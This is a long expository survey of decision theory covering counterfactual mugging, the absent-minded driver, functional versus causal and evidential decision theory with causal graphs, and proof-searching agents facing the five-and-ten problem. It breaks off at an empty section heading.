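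One commenter on Nesov's post argues that you should pay because, before the toss, you would want to be the sort of agent who pays, and being that sort of agent means paying when Omega asks. Another replies that the toss has already happened, so the even chance of $10,000 no longer exists. A causal theorist can say that paying, like one-boxing, is irrational even though the disposition to do it is worth having. Schwarz describes committing to one-box as turning your future self into an automaton that executes your plan and no longer decides based on its own information and goals. On that view, you can use a policy's value to judge whether it would be good to install in an agent, but not to settle what an agent that is still deciding should do. This view assumes that an agent must privilege its perspective at the time of decision, an assumption that Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*,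 attributes to standard decision theory.

Defenders of updateless choice reply that an agent that privileges the present will disagree with its earlier self. If it can foresee deals like Omega's and edit its own code, it has an incentive to remove the disagreement, and LessWrong's entry warns that such self-modification is risky in an AI. This is a good reason to build an updateless agent, but it gives an ordinary agent no reason to pay after the coin has landed.

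In Dai's theory, the agent's preferences can give it a reason to pay the $100. Its utility function covers the runs of every program on its list, including the one in which the coin lands heads, so it does get something for its money. An agent that cares only about the world it is in gets nothing by paying, and the model does not show that it ought to care about other worlds.

Some defenders use a symmetric version in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. Agents that pay are certain to end up $9,900 ahead, while agents that refuse get nothing. But this version no longer isolates the disputed step, because an evidential agent that has seen the coin may also pay, since paying is evidence that it would have paid on the other side. Framing also affects intuitions. LessWrong reports an argument by Yudkowsky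 that most people say they would pay if Omega were a familiar part of the environment and made such offers regularly. With regular offers, however, a reputation for paying earns real money later.

An updateless agent still needs a prior, which its builder has to choose. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to agents who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Before either meeting, the expected value of a policy of paying Omega is $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and that of refusing is $10,000 × *p*, so refusing is better if *p* is above about 0.33. An updateless agent that meets Omega still uses its original *p*, even though it now knows it has not met No-mega.

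### The absent-minded driver

A world program can also call a policy twice when there is no predictor. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. He needs to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. As Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* notes, only his poor memory links his two decisions.

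```python
def drive(policy):
    if policy("at an exit") == "leave":
        return 0
    if policy("at an exit") == "leave":
        return 4
    return 1
```

Without randomness, both calls return the same answer. Always leaving is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1, so he cannot get home. If he instead drives on with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

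The expected payoff has slope 4 − 6*p*, so it peaks at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give the driver 1.25. The policy itself can stay deterministic. In Dai's version, from the 2009 post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, each call receives its own random string, and the policy is a fixed function that leaves the highway on a third of the possible strings.

Piccione and Rubinstein's puzzle is about how the driver should reason on the road. Suppose first that he cannot randomise and has planned to drive on. When he comes to an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which beats the 1 he gets from his plan. He now wants to change the plan, even though his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing new, since he always knew he would reach an exit. But if his policy is to leave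 at any exit he reaches, this must be the first one, where leaving is worth 0, so he should drive on.

Randomising does not remove the conflict. Let α be his probability that he is at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein give his expected payoff as

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

This is largest at *p* = (7α − 3)/(6α), or at zero if that is negative. That value matches the plan only if α = 1, meaning he is certain he has not passed an exit. A driver who follows the plan reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so α should be 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. The formula then gives a probability of 1/3 for driving on. If he used that probability at both exits, he would average 1 instead of 4/3.

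Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the two stages differ but do not conflict. At an exit, the driver controls only what he does there. Piccione and Rubinstein's formula varies his behaviour at both exits together, while holding fixed a belief about his location that depends on that behaviour. Suppose he takes it as given that he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he is at the first exit, driving on is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. His options are then

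- leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- drive on: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

Dai thinks this is more complicated than the problem requires, since the driver could recompute the best plan at each exit and follow it. He notes that choices other than the best plan can also pass the test used by Aumann and colleagues, and that no choice passes if the driver cannot randomise. Always driving on fails the test because leaving looks better once the driver is on the road, and always leaving fails it too.

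A commenter tried to repair Piccione and Rubinstein's formula by letting α vary with *p*, so that α = 1/(1 + *p*). This gives 2V(p)/(1 + p), which is largest at about 0.53. The formula is still wrong as a guide to action because it averages over exits instead of trips, so it counts a trip past both exits twice. The updateless calculation avoids such mistakes because it doesn't depend on which exit the driver has reached. Another commenter granted that the calculation works but found it unsatisfying as an account of belief, since the driver surely has some probability of being at the first exit.

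### Whether the dispute is about the environment

Millidge claims that causal and functional theorists disagree about the environment and not about rationality. To get the causal version of Newcomb's problem, he adds a line after the second call:

```python
    action = policy()
    action = intervention()
```

The new line overwrites the policy's answer with one from outside the program. If the policy returns "one box" and the intervention replaces it with "two boxes", the agent leaves with $1,001,000. Millidge compares this to a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the agent's hardware at the last moment, which the predictor could not have foreseen. He says that causal decision theory is correct if agents can intervene in this way, and that functional decision theory is correct if they can affect the outcome only through the policy, which the predictor can read.

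A causal theorist would say she expects no such ray. Like a functional theorist, she would bet that two-boxers will find the opaque box empty. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes while accepting that one-boxers nearly always end up richer. If two people would make all the same bets about what will happen, it is hard to see what they disagree about in the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes causal decision theory as a view about which considerations make a choice rational. For the causal theorist, the extra line describes how she evaluates an action, not an event in the world.

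She evaluates it that way because of a principle that Schwarz states in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a discussion of a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The principle is that you should not choose an act if you know it would make you worse off than some alternative you can identify. One-boxing violates it because you know that two-boxing would get you $1,000 more. Ahmed argues that whatever supports the principle for single acts also supports a version for sequences of acts, and causal decision theory appears to violate that version. This may be a better objection than Millidge's, because it does not require the causal theorist to hold any odd belief about the predictor.

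Millidge's two programs show what each theory varies. When the policy is the input, changing it changes both calls, whereas the causal theorist changes only the last one, and running the programs cannot settle which comparison an agent should make.

### Where the calls go

The answers in this section depend on where the modeller wrote `policy`. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a saved copy of the agent, and the modeller writes the first line as `prediction = saved_copy()`. Now `policy` appears only once in the program, and taking both boxes scores $1,000 more whatever the copy returns. If the copy runs the same search as the agent, it also returns "two boxes", so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000. The search found the best policy for the program it was given, but the program did not encode the fact that the copy and the agent would make the same choice.

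Dai saw this difficulty in 2009. He distinguished programs that call S from programs that call another subroutine whose output is logically tied to that of S. The other subroutine might always agree with S, agree only on some inputs, or return only the first bit of S's output. He relied on the mathematical intuition to recognise such cases. Millidge's version has no equivalent, so the modeller must find every copy beforehand. Even then, several programs can seem to fit the same verbal description of a problem but lead to different actions. Agents that search for proofs about their own actions have to find such copies themselves.

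The programs above also call the policy without inspecting its code, so any two policies with the same outputs get the same score. This makes the problems fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. The time a policy takes to answer does not affect its score either, unless the modeller adds a line that lowers the score for it. Millidge's definition also allows environments that depend on the policy's code, because the environment receives the policy as a program and could inspect its text. If an environment rewarded only programs containing a certain comment, the search would return a program with that comment.

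The search runs outside the world program, as Alexei sits outside his video game, but it picks policies instead of button presses. In simple cases one can move the search inside. If the search goes into the slot in `newcomb`, each call tries the two fixed answers and returns "one box", and the agent gets the million. This works because neither fixed answer does any searching. If the candidates include the search itself, evaluating that candidate means running the search, which must evaluate the same candidate again, so the program never halts.

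## Causal graphs with a node for the decision procedure

In a world program, the modeller links the predictor to the agent by calling the same policy twice. A causal graph represents such links with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. An agent that reasons with a graph can treat its own output as an unknown variable. It never has to run itself, so it avoids the endless loop that arises when a search has to evaluate itself.

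Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the causal graph has arrows from pressure to the needle and from pressure to storms, but none between the needle and storms. Suppose the pressure is low one day in four, the needle always reads correctly, and storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 4% of other days. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.8. Someone who instead pushes the needle down learns nothing about the pressure, so they should keep to the overall probability of a storm, 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.23.

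The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a general rule for the second case. In a causal graph, each variable has a probability given its parents, which are the variables with arrows into it. The product of these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The operation do(X = v) sets X to the value v, cuts the arrows into X and leaves the rest of the graph alone. In the formula, this drops the factor for X and keeps the others. The change can then spread only along arrows out of X. So P(storm | needle low) is 0.8, while P(storm | do(needle low)) is 0.23.

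### Newcomb's problem drawn three times

A graph of Newcomb's problem needs five nodes. The agent's predisposition has one arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act both have arrows to the money.

An evidential agent conditions on her act. Taking one box is evidence about her predisposition, and therefore about the prediction and the contents of the opaque box. With a 99% accurate predictor, her expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, as calculated earlier.

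A causal agent applies the do-operator to the act. This removes the arrow from predisposition to act, which was the act's only connection to the prediction, so taking both boxes again yields $1,000 more than taking one.

Yudkowsky and Soares keep the do-operation but apply it to a different node. In place of the predisposition they put the output of the mathematical function that the agent computes when she decides. The predictor has a model of the agent, so her prediction depends on that output too. Setting the node to "one box" changes the act and also raises the probability of a full box to 0.99. Setting it to "two boxes" lowers that probability to 0.01. The figures are again $990,000 and $11,000, and the agent takes one box. This is functional decision theory (FDT), and the three rules differ only in what follows the bar:

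- EDT picks the *a* with the highest E(U | act = *a*)
- CDT picks the *a* with the highest E(U | do(act = *a*))
- FDT picks the *a* with the highest E(U | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

In the last line, P is the agent's probabilities, G is her graph and *x* is what she has observed. The graph therefore contains a node for the output of FDT on that same graph. Quining makes this self-reference possible, and the agent can have a node for her output without knowing what that output will be.

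Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. No signal passes between them, but anyone who imagines one correctly showing a different answer should imagine the other showing it too. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. But if both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other's colour.

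An agent who follows FDT can be nearly certain that she will take one box and that the box is full. She still leaves the extra $1,000, because when she evaluates taking both boxes, she sets the function node to "two boxes", and in that hypothetical the box is probably empty.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) applies FDT to a problem in which a causal agent cannot settle on an answer. Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death goes by a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. The man can stay, or he can flee to Aleppo and lose a night's sleep. If he is a causal agent, the more confident he is that he will be in one city, the better the other looks. Under FDT, the entry in the book varies with the output of his decision function, so Death finds him either way and he may as well stay and sleep.

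### The smoking lesion

In all of these problems the evidential agent chooses as FDT does. They part over the smoking lesion, which is the earlier smoking-gene problem with a lesion as the common cause of smoking and cancer. Say that smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent, cancer costs her 1,000,000, and the lesion always causes cancer. Of smokers, 80% have the lesion, and of non-smokers, 10%. If *p* is her probability of having the lesion before she considers either act, the three methods give these values:

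| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | 1,000 − 0.8 × 1,000,000 = −799,000 | −0.1 × 1,000,000 = −100,000 |
| Intervene on the act | 1,000 − *p* × 1,000,000 | −*p* × 1,000,000 |
| Intervene on the function | 1,000 − *p* × 1,000,000 | −*p* × 1,000,000 |

Conditioning favours abstaining by 699,000, but intervening on either the act or the function favours smoking by 1,000, because no arrow leads from either one to the lesion.

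A causal agent can use the same graph for the smoking lesion problem and for Newcomb's, with "lesion" in place of "predisposition" and "cancer" in place of "prediction". An FDT agent cannot, because the node for her decision function has an arrow to the prediction but none to the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares support this difference with an argument that a causal theorist should accept. If a causal agent is offered binding commitments in advance to take a single box and not to smoke, she will accept the first because it causes the predictor to fill the box, but refuse the second because it does nothing to prevent cancer.

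Evidential theorists can reply with the tickle defence, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Ellery Eells. If the lesion makes people smoke, it presumably does so by giving them a craving, and the agent can notice whether she has one. Suppose she does, and a share *c* of people with the craving have the lesion. Once she knows about the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Her expected payoff is 1,000 − *c* × 1,000,000 if she smokes and −*c* × 1,000,000 if she doesn't, so she smokes. By the same reasoning, she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem if she can tell what her predisposition is before she acts. An evidential theorist who wants to take one box and also smoke would have to explain why the agent can detect the craving but not the predisposition.

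Yudkowsky and Soares accept the tickle defence for the smoking lesion problem, which they call "badly confused". If everyone were an evidential agent who knew about the lesion, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The problem's percentages can hold only if the agent lives among people who decide differently from her and knows neither this nor her own desires. In their formal version, the lesion gives the agent a utility function on which smoking is worth $1,000 instead of −$1, and she can't tell which function she has. The gain from smoking is then only *p* × $1,000, where *p* is the probability that she has the lesion, because the output she is evaluating controls her body only if she has it.

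A better test for evidential theory is a case where knowing oneself does not help. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, asks it for $100 million. He sends the request only if either there is a scandal or the agent will pay on receiving it, but not both. So if the agent receives the request and pays, there is no scandal, and if it refuses, there is one. An evidential agent prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays, even if it knows its own desires perfectly.

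Refusing is the better policy. An agent that pays receives the request whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, compared with 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million for an agent that refuses. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, since neither the act nor the function has an arrow to the scandal. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that defenders of EDT such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price think medical cases like the lesion would have to be highly unusual to be a problem for the theory. The researcher's scheme is also unusual, but a program whose code other people can read is more vulnerable to it than a human.

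### What the agent does with an observation

Causal and evidential agents update their probabilities when they see something. An agent who follows FDT instead changes which node she sets. If she sees a full box, she sets the node for the function's output on the input "full", and she does not rule out that the box is empty. In an earlier draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares call FDT a generalisation of Dai's updateless decision theory, and the two theories are most alike in how they treat observations.

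Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor put in the million if and only if she expected the agent to take one box on seeing it full. The agent sees a million dollars. If she finds an empty box she will take both, so her two possible outputs on "full" are worth

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

The agent takes only one of the two transparent boxes and leaves $1,000 that she can see in the other. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is no odder than keeping a promise in a problem from Derek Parfit. A driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue a hitchhiker from the desert only if he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Once there, he gains nothing by paying, but people who would not pay rarely get there. The two problems have the same structure, yet many people think the hitchhiker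 should pay and would still take both transparent boxes.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb on the left if and only if the simulation went right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases and left a note with her prediction, "right". FDT recommends going left because, if the output of the agent's decision function in this situation were "left", there would almost certainly be no bomb and she would save $100. This holds as long as burning to death is less than 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar. MacAskill thinks any decision theory should, at a minimum, recommend the option with the highest payoff when an agent has no uncertainty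 about her situation or the payoffs.

A defender can answer that agents who would go left almost never see a bomb, and that judging them by the one case in a trillion trillion is like judging a bet by the throw that lost. A commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory* similarly argues that, in blackmail and transparent-box problems, the situations where FDT does worse are less likely than those where it does better. Schwarz grants that selfish agents who follow FDT often do better on average across a population. He prefers to compare theories over a range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and on that measure CDT usually does better. The dispute is the same as the one over counterfactual mugging, but with higher stakes, and the graph does not settle it.

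One of Schwarz's own cases depends on the function node more directly. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. The function node therefore has arrows to both the father's decision and the son's, and setting it to "no children" makes it likely that the son never existed. The son would rather exist in misery than not exist, so under FDT he has children. The commenter objects that if father and son are perfect copies, the story needs an endless line of fathers in the same position. Schwarz replies that he meant the match to be imperfect, and that he can't see how FDT does better here, even statistically.

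### Decision nodes and rule nodes

Soares and Fallenstein note that many AI systems already use causal decision theory implicitly, in the form of decision networks. Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced these graphs, also called influence diagrams, for decision analysis. The graphs have three kinds of node. Chance nodes, usually drawn as ovals, have probabilities given their parents. Decision nodes, usually rectangles, have no probabilities, because the agent will choose their values. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, give the payoff.

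An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the parent when she decides. In the umbrella problem, an arrow from weather to umbrella allows four decision rules, the same four as the rows of Garrabrant's frame. Without the arrow there are two. Solving the diagram means finding the rule with the highest expected utility. Newcomb's prediction is a chance node with no arrow to or from the decision, so the best rule is to take both boxes. To make taking one box the best rule, a modeller would have to draw an arrow from the decision to the prediction, even though the prediction comes first.

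Diagrams for several players have decision and utility nodes for each player. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond et al., 2023) "mechanises" these diagrams by giving every variable a second node for the mechanism that produces it. The mechanism of a decision is the player's decision rule, and arrows between the rule nodes show whose rule responds to whose. Suppose a worker decides whether to get a degree, and an employer who sees the degree but not the worker's talent decides whether to hire him. The employer should hire graduates if only talented workers get degrees, but she can't infer talent from a degree if everybody gets one. Each player's best rule depends on the other's, so arrows run both ways between the two rule nodes.

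The extra nodes separate two interventions that an ordinary diagram does not distinguish. If somebody gives one worker a degree after the worker and the employer have settled on their rules, the employer treats him as she would any other graduate. If a law gives every worker a degree and the employer knows this in advance, she may change her rule. We can also describe Newcomb's predictor as a player whose rule responds to the agent's rule. Taking two boxes is then better if we intervene on the agent's act, while taking one is better if we intervene on the agent's rule.

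A rule node still differs from the function node in FDT. An arrow between rule nodes usually means that one player works out a good response to the other, but two copies of a program make the same decision because they compute the same thing, and neither has to respond to the other. To represent the copies, the modeller would have to give both decisions a single rule node, which requires knowing that the programs are copies.

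### Who supplies the graph

The main objection to FDT concerns this last requirement. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To apply FDT, an agent needs a graph showing what depends on the output of its decision function.
2. Nobody has a general account of which physical processes compute that function, or one close enough to it to count.
3. To compare outputs, the agent must suppose that the function returns a value it does not return, which is mathematically impossible, and nobody has a general account of what else would then be different.
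4. So FDT has no definite recommendation in most problems until somebody supplies these accounts.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the agent needs the graph, which their formula takes as an input, and they call learning such graphs from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They point out that CDT takes its graph as an input too. Soares and Fallenstein add that even a causal graph is hard to justify if it has a single node for the agent's action, since many transistors produce that action. If some calculations could overheat the agent, a graph without the transistors may leave out something that matters. CDT still has an advantage, because Pearl has explained how to discover causal arrows from data, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no comparable method exists for the arrows that only FDT uses.

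In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Even finding every exact copy would not be enough. They imagine an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, setting the function node to cooperate gives an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, and setting it to defect gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. This calculation requires an arrow from the agent's function to the opponent's action. A search for exact copies would miss that arrow, and defecting would then look better.

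MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If "−" means the same abroad as at home, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum. If the foreigners use "−" to mark positive numbers, both calculators compute the same sums and differ only in notation. Nothing in the machines determines which description is right. If he is correct, then whether a predictor who simulates the agent is running the agent's algorithm depends on how one reads her simulation's output. A looser standard that accepts any reading would count too many processes as running the algorithm. If almost any process computes many functions under some reading, part of the US economy might happen to compute the agent's, and the agent would have to imagine the economy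 changing with its choice.

MacAskill also notes that most ways of predicting people involve nothing like running their algorithm. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor goes by nationality. FDT then seems to treat the match as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested to him that defenders could accept this. MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. There is also no obvious boundary between mere correlation and running the agent's algorithm. Suppose a lesion causes people to take one box and also, through some physical process, causes the money to be there. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that the process includes a person who looks at the lesion and fills the box accordingly. If that person understands enough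 about what they are doing, FDT recommends taking one box.

Conditionals with an impossible "if" clause, such as the ones FDT needs, are called counterpossibles. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz observes that mathematicians who suppose a falsehood accept whatever they can derive from it, including the contradiction that ends the proof. By that standard, if FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million, and any other claim about it would also hold. MacAskill instead tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and concludes that it would have no atoms, because the laws of nature depend on arithmetic.

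Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They add that an agent only needs to answer narrow questions, such as how a predictor would respond to a different output. The example is weaker than it looks because nobody has settled the conjecture, while an agent that can easily work out its own output is more like a mathematician who already has a proof.

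Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents can avoid impossible suppositions, an idea Schwarz had also raised. Just as the number of planets could have been seven, although eight could not have been seven, "my decision algorithm" can pick out different functions in different possible worlds. A human who wonders what would happen if her algorithm recommended one box can imagine having a different algorithm. Kocurek says this is enough to get FDT's answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

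Imagining that the agent runs a different algorithm may not be enough for twins. If the agent had run a different algorithm, a predictor who examined it would have found that one. But if two agents arrived at the same algorithm independently, changing one leaves the other as it was, just as a calculator in Paris would still add if the one in Tokyo had been built to multiply. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a version of FDT in which the agent imagines running a different function, and rejected it for a related reason. The agent would have to imagine every predictor of its actual function predicting the replacement instead, which brings back the original difficulty.

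Kocurek also accepts that his solution may fail for the agents the theory was designed for. A program that can read its own source code may be certain which function it computes, and may hold that fixed in everything it supposes, so it has to reason about that function returning something it does not return. Schwarz doubts that such an agent's beliefs could obey the laws of probability, because it would be certain of the axioms of arithmetic and also of something they rule out. Kocurek answers that the agent can use its logical words in a non-standard sense while the theorist describing it uses them in the ordinary one, and that its probabilities then obey the laws as the theorist states them. The agent would explore other interpretations of its own terms to find out what follows from an impossibility. Kocurek does not claim this is a complete theory, because there are vastly many interpretations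 and people somehow consider only a few reasonable ones.

Soares and Fallenstein had described the same gap in their own graph-based approach. They could say that changing the agent's algorithm changes an opponent defined as copying it 80% of the time, but not how it affects an opponent that relies on a rough model of the agent's behavior and never refers to the algorithm. They wanted an account of how changing one logical fact can affect another, and were not sure that a satisfactory one exists. Their other attempt uses no graph and instead has the agent search for proofs of what follows from each of its possible outputs.

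## An agent that searches for proofs about its own actions

Vladimir Slepnev had already described an agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). In his setup, a world program, `world()`, calls `agent()` and returns a utility. Both programs are deterministic and take no input. The agent has the source code of both, so it is uncertain only about what it has not yet worked out. The aim is to write one agent that does well in many worlds without knowing in advance what they contain.

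```
agent():
    go through every proof up to a fixed length
    record each theorem of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U"
    return the A from the recorded theorem with the highest U
```

Here A is an action and U is a number. If the search finds no such theorem, the agent returns a default action. The agent always halts, because there are only finitely many proofs up to a given length and it reasons about `world()` without running it.

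### Newcomb's problem by proof

Let 1 stand for taking one box and 2 for taking both:

```python
def world():
    opaque_box = 1_000_000 if agent() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return opaque_box
    return opaque_box + 1_000
```

The agent finds a short proof of what each action yields, and neither proof looks inside the agent's code. So it records two theorems and takes one box:

- agent()==1 implies world()==1000000
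- agent()==2 implies world()==1000

The theorem about two boxes has a false premise, since the agent returns 1. In formal logic, "P implies Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false, so every conditional with a false premise is true. Thus agent()==2 implies world()==1000, but it also implies world()==5000000. An agent that proved the second implication would take both boxes and get $1,000.

This can't happen if the agent's formal system is sound, and a commenter on Slepnev's post explained why. Let *x* be the action the agent returns and *y* the other, and assume the length limit leaves some room beyond the two easy proofs.

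1. "agent()==*x*" is true, so a sound system can prove "agent()==*x* implies world()==U" for only one U, which is the utility the world really returns.
2. The agent returned *x*, so it recorded no higher utility for *y*.
3. Suppose it recorded two different utilities for *y*. Then "agent()==*y*" implies that the world returns two different numbers. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could also prove that *y* yields more than *x*, which step 2 rules out.
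4. Each action therefore has at most one utility on record. The two easy theorems are the only ones, and 1,000,000 is the larger number, so *x* is 1.

The agent cannot use this argument to predict its own choice, because it would have to assume that its own proof system is sound. Suppose it proved, well within its search limit, that it would take one box. It could then prove in a few more lines that taking both boxes yields a billion, because it would have refuted "agent()==2", and a refuted premise implies anything. It would therefore take both boxes, and its system would have proved a falsehood. A correct proof that it takes one box does exist, because one can trace the agent's run step by step. That proof is too long for the agent's search, but an outside observer with a higher limit can find it.

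Another commenter tried to state the agent's goal as an axiom: the agent does not take an action if another action implies more utility. Together with the facts about the boxes, this proves that the agent takes one box. But a false statement implies anything, so "the agent takes both boxes" now implies a utility of a billion. By the same axiom, the agent does not take one box, which is a contradiction. The rule that turns theorems into actions therefore has to be in the agent's program, not in the theory it uses to prove them.

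### A world that does not mention the agent

One reader asked why the agent should bother with proofs. It could replace every call to `agent()` by 1, then by 2, run the world each time and compare the results. Slepnev admitted that his search adds little when all the calls are in plain view. It helps when they are not, as Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, shows with a variant of the program:

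```python
def world():
    opaque_box = 1_000_000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    if agent() == 1:
        return opaque_box
    return opaque_box + 1_000
```

Here `predictor()` always returns the same output as `agent()`, but the two programs may otherwise differ. Replacing `agent()` with a constant does not change the prediction, so taking both boxes appears to earn $1,000 more. The search over policies made the same mistake with `saved_copy()`. An agent that searches for proofs can prove that the two programs return the same output. If the proof fits within the limit, the agent proves the same two theorems as before and takes one box.

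`world()` doesn't need to call `agent()` either. In a comment on Slepnev's post, Nesov has the agent run a third program, whose text does not appear in `world()`. If the agent can prove that its output matches those of the two programs that do appear there, it makes the same decision.

For this reason Nesov thinks a decision problem should not specify how the outcome depends on the agent. If the modeller writes the world as a function of the action, that link is obvious, and the agent may neglect the equally important link through the predictor. He would insert the agent's code into the world, keep no record of where it went, and leave the agent to work out all the dependencies. The result is a constant program, which has no parameters and a single output. The agent usually cannot compute that output beforehand, but by choosing, it can make statements about its own decision true, along with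 whatever follows from them.

On this view, an agent's preferences are also a fixed program, the one that computes its utility. The agent doesn't need to assign values to worlds in which it acts differently, because those worlds exist only as premises in its proofs. But the way the program is written matters. A program containing only `return 1_000_000` has the same output as Newcomb's problem with a one-boxing agent, but it gives the agent nothing to control. When a commenter worried that two programs with the same output might allow different proofs, Nesov replied that the definition of the output number matters and its value doesn't matter at all.

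With proof search, nobody has to supply the graph for functional decision theory, because the links between programs are theorems. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the agent's instructions can be very short, since finding every copy of the agent is left to the proof. But if the predictor's code is obscure enough, no proof that the predictor agrees with the agent will fit within the limit. The model also covers only fair problems, since a world that read the agent's code could penalise any particular agent.

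### Taking the five

Slepnev's argument depends on how his agent uses the theorems it finds, and the five-and-ten problem shows that a small change to this rule can ruin the argument. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a post on the same forum, gives a reasonable-sounding rule to an agent offered five dollars or ten. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the five is better, takes the five if it finds one, and otherwise takes the ten.

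```
world():
    return agent()

agent():
    search every proof up to a fixed length for a theorem of the form
        "agent()==5 implies world()==x, and
         agent()==10 implies world()==y", where x > y
    if there is one, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

One would expect the search to fail. But let X be the sentence "agent()==5 implies world()==5, and agent()==10 implies world()==0".

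1. Suppose X has a proof within the limit.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, this is a proof of the kind the agent is looking for, so the agent returns 5.
3. The world then returns 5, so the first half of X is true.
4. "agent()==10" is false. This false premise makes the second half of X true, and would do so with any other number in place of 0.
5. So if X has a proof, X is true. Steps 2 to 4 use only the code of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can carry them out. It therefore proves □X → X.
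6. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves X.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Because the search has a limit, □X must mean "X has a proof within the limit", and step 6 needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. The derivation works if the limit is high enough, so a longer search can make the outcome worse.

The proof of X is called a spurious proof. It is valid, but X is true only because the agent acts on it. The agent can also prove the obvious theorem that taking the ten yields 10. This theorem doesn't contradict X, and together they correctly imply that the agent will not take the ten. But the agent's code has no instruction to act on the obvious theorem. Slepnev's 2010 agent would record that theorem and take the ten. If that agent also found a proof in a sound system that the ten yields 0, it would have two utilities on record for the ten, which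 his argument rules out.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* explains the mistake with a starker choice, between drinking coffee and killing oneself. Suppose an agent's rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. By Löb's theorem it kills itself, although a proof that you will do something is not a reason to do it. The five-and-ten agent in effect follows the same rule. If it can prove that it will take the five, it can refute "agent()==10" and therefore prove that the ten is worth nothing, so it takes the five.

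A spurious proof misleads the agent only about the action it rejects. Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (2013), starts from an agent that takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves some goal. If its proof system is sound, any action it takes will achieve the goal, because taking the action makes the theorem's premise true. But if the goal is to get at least five dollars, the agent may take the five instead of the ten. Requiring it to get the most money available would bring back the comparison with the ten.

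### A valid proof from a bad source

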